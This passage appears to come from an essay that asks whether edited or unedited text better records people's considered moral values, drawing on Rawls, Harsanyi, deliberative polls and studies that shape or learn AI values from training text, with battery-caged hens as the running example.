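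Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested a value closer to the question about hens, and their result was much less durable. They trained a Llama 3.1 model on about 2,500 invented documents, many in the form of institutional reports or policy papers. The documents treated animal welfare as a presupposed norm, something that competent institutions naturally consider, and never said that anyone should care about animals. The researchers found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, then gave both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals.

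| Ordinary examples afterwards | ANIMA score after documents (%) | ANIMA score after questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents had a large effect at first, but after 5,000 ordinary examples the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. The first comparison is also uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did. The paper lists gains in compassion that survive later fine-tuning among its contributions, but these scores don't support that claim. A separate gain in compassion towards humans did survive, compared with a model trained on documents about urban density.

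Post-training erased most of the effect of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals, even though the post-training data didn't include anything about animals. Post-training can therefore overwrite more than what it addresses, contrary to what Tice and colleagues' experiment might suggest. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the results differ because of the order of training. They added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before any post-training. Tice and colleagues also used far more text, with about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

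## Does edited text record considered values better than unedited text?

If developers can change a model's moral stance by changing its training text, they have to decide which text better reflects what people value. Edited text seems the natural choice because somebody has checked it, though editors seldom ask whether an author will hold the same view next year. By contrast, the former shed worker who posts "honestly yeah, it's wrong" may have typed it in ten seconds, and might reword or retract it after a week's thought.

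Considered values are those a person would affirm after calm, informed reflection. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi each described what such reflection requires, and their conditions make the comparison between edited and unedited text more precise.

### Rawls on considered judgments

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests. He proposed collecting the moral judgments of competent people and then searching for principles that would lead to the same judgments. Competence in his sense is fairly common and requires normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, a willingness to weigh reasons and reconsider, and enough imagination to treat other people's interests as carefully as one's own.

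A competent person can still judge badly when frightened or bribed, so Rawls counted a judgment as considered only if it met seven conditions:

1. The person won't suffer for making it.
2. The person has nothing to gain from it.
3. It concerns an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one.
4. The person has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
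5. The person feels certain of it.
6. Competent people at other times and places have judged similar cases the same way.
7. The person didn't reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls included condition 7 because he wanted to test principles against judgments, and a judgment derived from a principle can't test that principle, though the condition may seem odd in an account of reflection. Condition 6 is very demanding. If competent people are split over battery cages, no judgment about the cages is considered in this sense, so no corpus could contain one.

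Rawls required less in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that considered judgments in that book come from people with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. These people are reasonably well informed, aren't scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose. Rawls also set aside judgments people make hesitantly.

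Critics object to that last step. The encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right commitments who also sees some appeal in equality and liberty, but without much confidence. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would leave only the extreme ones. An editor could do the same to a column by cutting a sentence that begins "I'm not sure, but".

A considered judgment can be grossly mistaken, even when the person making it is calm, informed and sure. Text that accurately records considered values may therefore record bad ones.

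### Harsanyi on informed preferences

In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to choosing. Both kinds concern what people want, not their judgments of right and wrong.

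*Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A. Better information would change which medicine he asks for, but not his wish to recover. A shopper who buys eggs from caged hens because the carton shows a meadow may be in Ron's position.

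Harsanyi also rejects what he calls spurious preferences, including those that people profess because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. Some of these people eventually convince themselves that they hold these preferences, so a sincerely stated preference can still be spurious. He adds that nobody can observe an informed preference directly, since it is one the person *would* have if informed. A researcher could only try to infer it, whether from a newspaper column or a forum post.

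When Harsanyi considers the good of society rather than of individuals, he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, although he accepts that these may be someone's true preferences. Similarly, a moderator who deletes malicious comments from a corpus makes the remaining text kinder, but it may be a less accurate record of what people want, because some people are malicious even after careful thought.

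### Revision, criticism and gatekeeping

Editing combines three processes that affect a text in different ways. One is revision, in which the author waits, rereads the text and changes it. Revision is the most like reflection, since the author has time to calm down and look things up. But it doesn't require an editor. A blogger may spend a month on a post, while a reporter with a deadline may have an hour.

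Criticism requires an author to deal with someone else's objections. If the critic sees the matter differently from the author, this helps to meet Rawls's demand that everyone concerned get a hearing. Copy editing that only corrects punctuation doesn't raise such objections.

On Wikipedia, the amount of discussion behind an article depends on the language. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.54 between the length of an English article's talk page and a measure of how controversial the article was. Hungarian editors generally reverted versions they disliked without discussion, while Czech and Spanish editors were more cooperative on talk pages. Articles in two languages could therefore look equally polished even if editors had debated only one of them.

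Gatekeeping is the decision whether to publish. It doesn't change what the author thinks, but it does change which judgments reach readers and training corpora. Let $p$ be the share of submitted letters that condemn battery cages. If an editor prints a fraction $a$ of those letters and a fraction $b$ of the others, the share $P$ of printed letters that condemn cages satisfies

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

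Suppose a newspaper receives 100 letters, 60 of which condemn cages, and prints ten from each side for balance. Then $a$ is 1/6 and $b$ is 1/4, and the odds fall from 1.5 among the letters received to 1 among those printed. A reader who took the printed letters as a sample would wrongly think the correspondents were evenly divided. Correcting the error requires knowing how many letters the editor rejected on each side, which newspapers rarely publish.

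Editors can apply different rules to different parts of the same newspaper. *Working the fringes* (Young, 2011), a study of letters to the editor about climate change, describes the letters page as where standard media norms are weakest and non-journalistic narratives can get in. A view's absence from the news pages is therefore weak evidence that even the newspaper's own readers reject it.

The table gives a rough assessment of how each process affects four of the conditions that Rawls and Harsanyi set.

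| Condition | Revision | Criticism | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author is calm | Helps | Varies | Little effect |
| The author knows the facts | Helps if they check | Helps if critics know more | Keeps out some errors |
| All sides get a hearing | Little effect | Helps if critics disagree | Depends on the gatekeeper |
| The author has nothing to fear or gain | Little effect | Can add fear | Can add both |

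Gatekeeping can make the last condition harder to meet because authors want to be published. A freelance writer who knows what an editor likes has a reason to write it.

### Does discussion change people's views?

Criticism matters here only if it can change minds. Deliberative polls test this by surveying a random sample of citizens, bringing them together for moderated discussion with balanced briefing papers and a chance to question experts, and then surveying them again.

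In 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States took part in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues compared them with a control group who answered the same questions but didn't attend. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving children government-funded bonds at birth fell from 62% to 21%. These are among the most striking results, but the researchers report large changes overall, and the parties generally moved closer together on the most polarised proposals.

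Discussion can also move people's views further apart. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had small groups in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups from Boulder were liberal and those from Colorado Springs were conservative. After talking to people who mostly agreed with them, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers.

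Besides having a different mix of people, the Colorado groups had far less time and no experts to question. Still, the two experiments suggest that the benefit of criticism depends on who the critics are. A columnist whose editor shares her politics may get the kind of criticism that the Colorado groups got. *MOKA* (2023), a study of news, found that highly partisan outlets used the most moral language and centrist outlets the least. This would fit the Colorado result, although partisan outlets may simply hire people who moralize.

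Neither experiment shows that anyone's values changed. A Democrat who stopped supporting bonds for children may have learned what they would cost and still want poor children to have a better start, just as Ron still wants to recover. If so, discussion brought people closer to their informed preferences, and what they wrote afterwards would be a better guide to their values than what they wrote before. The experiments are good evidence that informed, balanced criticism helps, but not that a newspaper's ordinary editing has the same effect.

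### Where editing helps

A published court ruling probably comes closest to meeting Rawls's conditions. A judge shouldn't have a stake in the case, often has a secure post, and must hear both sides of an actual dispute. The judge gives reasons and signs the ruling, and a higher court can overturn it. Precedent also leads courts to decide similar cases the same way. Rawls expected to find considered judgments in parts of legal procedure, as well as in common-sense morality.

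A ruling still fails condition 7, because a judge consciously applies the law. A court that lets a farmer keep hens in cages may have decided only that no statute forbids it, and the judge could think the cages cruel without saying so.

Most newspapers and books meet fewer of the conditions than court rulings do, but editing can help them meet more. An editor can make a columnist correct a false claim about hens' bones, and a night's delay can give her time to cut an insult she would have regretted. The columnist also has to give reasons. On Rawls's account, a considered judgment only states a preference in view of the facts, without reasons, but reasons help a reader work out what the author would think if she were better informed. If she condemns cages because she wrongly believes they spread disease, she may change her mind when corrected. A reader can infer much less from a remark like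 "I still won't buy the cheap ones", which gives no reason.

Authors also have to answer for what they sign. Dillon et al. (2018) collected readers' comments on two Associated Press articles from four websites and found that anonymous comments were less civil and less polite than those posted through Facebook profiles. The study covered only two articles, and probably different people on each site, so it can't show that signing a comment makes the same person more polite. Politeness is also a poor measure of thought, since a rude comment can express a view the writer has held for decades.

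### Where editing makes the record worse

More editing can make text worse evidence of anyone's considered values when its publisher gains if readers believe it. The egg producer's web page fails condition 2 for this reason, though it may well be the most carefully checked text about the company's hens. A lawyer has read it, a manager has approved it, and nobody wrote it in anger, but each further review probably makes it better at protecting the company.

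Editors also enforce their publication's own norms, and the people they publish are a small and unrepresentative group. If defenders of edited text replied that professional authors are better judges than most, Rawls would want evidence. He criticised ideologies for claiming that some race, class or institutional group has a monopoly of the truth about justice, when belonging to such a group has no known connection with gaining knowledge. Treating publication as proof of competence risks the same mistake. The philosopher Edward notes that Rawls recommends his procedure to all his readers, philosophers or not.

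A further problem with neutral prose is that it leaves out the writer's own values, and a value can only be considered if somebody holds it. In an example from *Mind Your POV* (2018), a study of Wikipedia's neutrality norm, an editor replaces "dictated" with "overseen". The new word is fairer to whoever was in charge, but it removes any objection the original writer had to how that person used their power. The finished article is a good source for which moral views exist and who has expressed them, but no one affirms those views in it. Quality filters can add to this loss, since at least one gave slightly lower scores to opinion pieces in the first or second person.

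### What unedited text adds

Many people who never publish an article write comments, reviews and forum posts, and they often say how they feel. In the Engaging News Project's survey of commenters and comment readers, 56.0% of those who comment on news said they do so to express an opinion or emotion. Strong feeling can distort judgment, but it can also show how much something matters to a person, which an even-handed summary does not.

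Forums also contain many of the ordinary conflicts that Rawls wanted to study. On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel, perhaps over a wedding invitation, and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The strangers usually have nothing to gain and little to fear, and the case is real if the story is true. In these respects their verdicts meet Rawls's conditions better than many newspaper columns do, but they fail condition 4 badly because only one side tells the story.

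Unedited text can also contain direct experience. Rawls wanted judges to know the interests at stake, from their own lives if possible and otherwise by imagination. He meant human interests, but the forum poster gained a comparable knowledge of hens from her summer in the sheds. A columnist would have to get that knowledge from someone like her.

However, forum users also write for an audience. *Quieting the Commenters* applies the "spiral of silence" theory to news sites. Under this theory, people who fear isolation keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. In the Engaging News Project's survey, 33.9% of commenters and 40.9% of comment readers named argumentative comments as a reason to stay away. Two thirds (66.6%) agreed that anonymity lets people express ideas they might otherwise be afraid to express.

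Morales and Samahita (2025) provide better evidence in *Conformity and Silence*. In preregistered online experiments in 2021 and 2023, they asked Americans for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish those views online. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish. Participants who knew their answers might be published also expressed less conservative views.

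Participants' answers shifted towards the views they were more willing to publish, which looks more like social pressure than reflection, although knowing that others will read an answer may also make someone think harder about it. Under Rawls's condition 1, social pressure counts as a distortion. It affects signed columns at least as much as forum posts, so holding authors accountable for their words can make text more careful but less honest.

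### Comparisons of the two kinds of text

The best study would collect unedited and edited answers to the same moral question from the same people, then compare both with what those people thought after informed discussion. No such study seems to exist, and the available comparisons are much rougher.

*MOKA* compares the moral language of news and social media, using categories from a psychological theory of morality. Care and harm was the most common category in both, and both had little about purity and disgust. News had a far higher proportion of language about authority and subversion, while social media had more about fairness and cheating.

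According to the study, the news emphasizes authority because it is largely about politicians and other rulers, and the social media data puts more emphasis on fairness because it included "Am I the Asshole?", which is about people wronging each other. These proportions therefore reflect what the writers were discussing and are not a reliable measure of how much people care about authority or fairness. A newspaper that reported on family quarrels would presumably use more of the language of fairness, even if its editors and readers stayed the same.

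Wikipedia allows a closer comparison, since the same people write the articles and the talk pages. The talk-page passages Becker and colleagues collected include moral demands about how articles should be written. One contributor tells another that an encyclopedia shouldn't express certain judgments, and suggests that the other person's attitude may not be neutral enough. Another insists that a neutral description must give balanced attention to whatever shaped both the past and the present.

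The talk pages show that these editors have moral commitments, which a researcher who read only the articles might miss. But the commitments shown there concern fairness in describing a subject. For example, a talk page about battery cages could reveal a good deal about how editors think sources should be handled, but very little about their views on the treatment of hens.

### One county, two records

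The two records can differ widely, as in this invented case. A farmer wants to build a cage unit in a county of 10,000 adults. If asked privately, 45% of them would call the cages wrong and 55% would not.

The local newspaper receives 100 letters, 60 against the cages and 40 in favour, and prints ten from each side. To fit the page, the editor trims each letter to its main argument. The printed letters are mostly about jobs, traffic and whether the unit meets welfare regulations.

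Anyone can comment on the newspaper's website. About the cages, 6% of the people who think they are wrong post a comment. Only 1% of the others do, because people who don't mind something rarely write to say so. The website therefore receives 270 comments against the cages and 55 in favour. Many of the 270 describe the hens' suffering, and several abuse the farmer.

| Source | Share against cages (%) | What the writers mostly discuss |
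|---|---|---|
| Private answers | 45 | Unknown |
| Letters received | 60 | Unknown |
| Letters printed | 50 | Jobs, traffic, regulations |
| Comments posted | 83 | Suffering |

A model developer who trusted edited text would infer that the county is evenly split and that its people care mainly about employment and the rules, while one who trusted comments would infer that a large majority condemn the cages out of sympathy for the hens. The letters are closer to the true figure only by coincidence, because the newspaper prints equal numbers from each side on every subject. If 90% of the county had opposed the cages, the printed letters would still have been evenly divided, and the comments would have been much closer.

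The formula for letters also works for comments, with $a$ and $b$ as the shares of people on each side who decide to post. The comments in this example are still a selected sample, even though nobody screens them. Adding more comments selected in the same way would make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

Both records also leave out what people would think after reflection. Some who condemn the cages might change their minds on learning that other systems have higher rates of some diseases, and some who don't mind the cages might change theirs after a short visit to a shed. A deliberative poll of the county could measure these changes. A secret ballot is a simpler, weaker test, but it protects voters from the consequences of their answers. In Massachusetts in 2016, more than three quarters of voters supported a ban on selling eggs from closely confined hens. This result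 doesn't show what they value most, since a person can vote for the ban and still buy the cheapest eggs available.

### Proposals to learn values from text

Some computer scientists have proposed that machines should learn human values partly from writing. In an essay for Edge, Stuart Russell warns that a machine can pursue a goal very well and still make terrible decisions if the goal doesn't match what people want. He suggests that machines could infer people's goals from their behaviour. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee, without adopting drinking coffee as its own goal.

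Russell is optimistic partly because so much evidence exists. Most of what people have written or filmed is about human actions and, he stresses, people's attitudes to those actions. He compares this with customary international law, which rests on what states usually do out of a sense of obligation. The comparison depends on the attitudes, because behaviour alone can't show whether a state felt obliged to act or merely found it convenient. A corpus of neutral prose would be a good source for the actions but contain few attitudes in the writers' own voices.

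Russell also admits that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and that values vary by region. To address this, he proposes that a machine start with very broad assumptions about what people might value, avoid risks, and talk with people at length and explore their literature and history before it does anything serious. Text is only a starting point in this plan, and people can correct what the machine infers from it. He doesn't discuss whether edited writing is a better starting point than unedited writing.

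*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on a small scale with a carefully edited source, *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every sentence comes with a moral label. The researchers chose a children's comic because most writers assume readers already know the norms in a story and leave them unstated. They used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because social conventions had changed so much since 1940.

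The researchers replaced the characters' names with pronouns, trained several models on half of the 1,387 sentences, and tested them on the other half. The best model, a version of BERT, matched the comic's label 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% for twenty human participants.

The model's better score is a reason to doubt what it learned. It had studied hundreds of sentences from the same strip, while the participants had to rely on their own sense of proper behaviour. The model learned the magazine's standard well, and where that standard differed from people's own judgments, it could score higher only by following the magazine.

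Further tests used plot ideas from a 1928 guide for writers and plot summaries of science fiction. Frazier and colleagues asked five people to label each event and consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. They then discarded events on which the labellers disagreed too much, reducing the plot ideas from 900 to 555 and the science fiction events from 800 to 445. This makes the test cleaner but removes the cases where people's norms differ, which would probably have included battery cages.

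The instruction about surprise also shows how much norms can differ from considered values. Frazier and colleagues call behaviour normative if it conforms to what a society expects. In slides included in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), Mark Riedl, one of the researchers, distinguishes value alignment, which stops a system from acting against human values, from normative alignment, which steers it towards what a society and culture expect. He adds that the "human values" in such work are often Western ones. Keeping hens for eggs is expected almost everywhere, so a system that learned norms from stories would accept it, whether or not people would still endorse it after careful thought.

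A follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), uses what a model has learned from such stories to train an agent, a program that learns from rewards for its actions. The agent earns one reward for completing the task and another for behaving normatively. The paper presents this separation as an advantage because the task's designer can concentrate on the task and leave values to the second reward. But whoever chooses the stories still determines whose norms the agent follows.

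Sen and Williams raise a deeper objection in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*. A person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom, and social conditioning can keep people from wanting things they would value. Neither newspapers nor private diaries would then record these desires. Harsanyi could answer that such people would want freedom if they were fully informed, but nobody could learn this from their writing alone.

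Researchers could use more text that shows the same person before and after criticism. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. For edited text, successive editions of a book can show how a writer responded to criticism. Comparing the two would help show whether the changes writers make for an editor resemble those people make when an argument persuades them.
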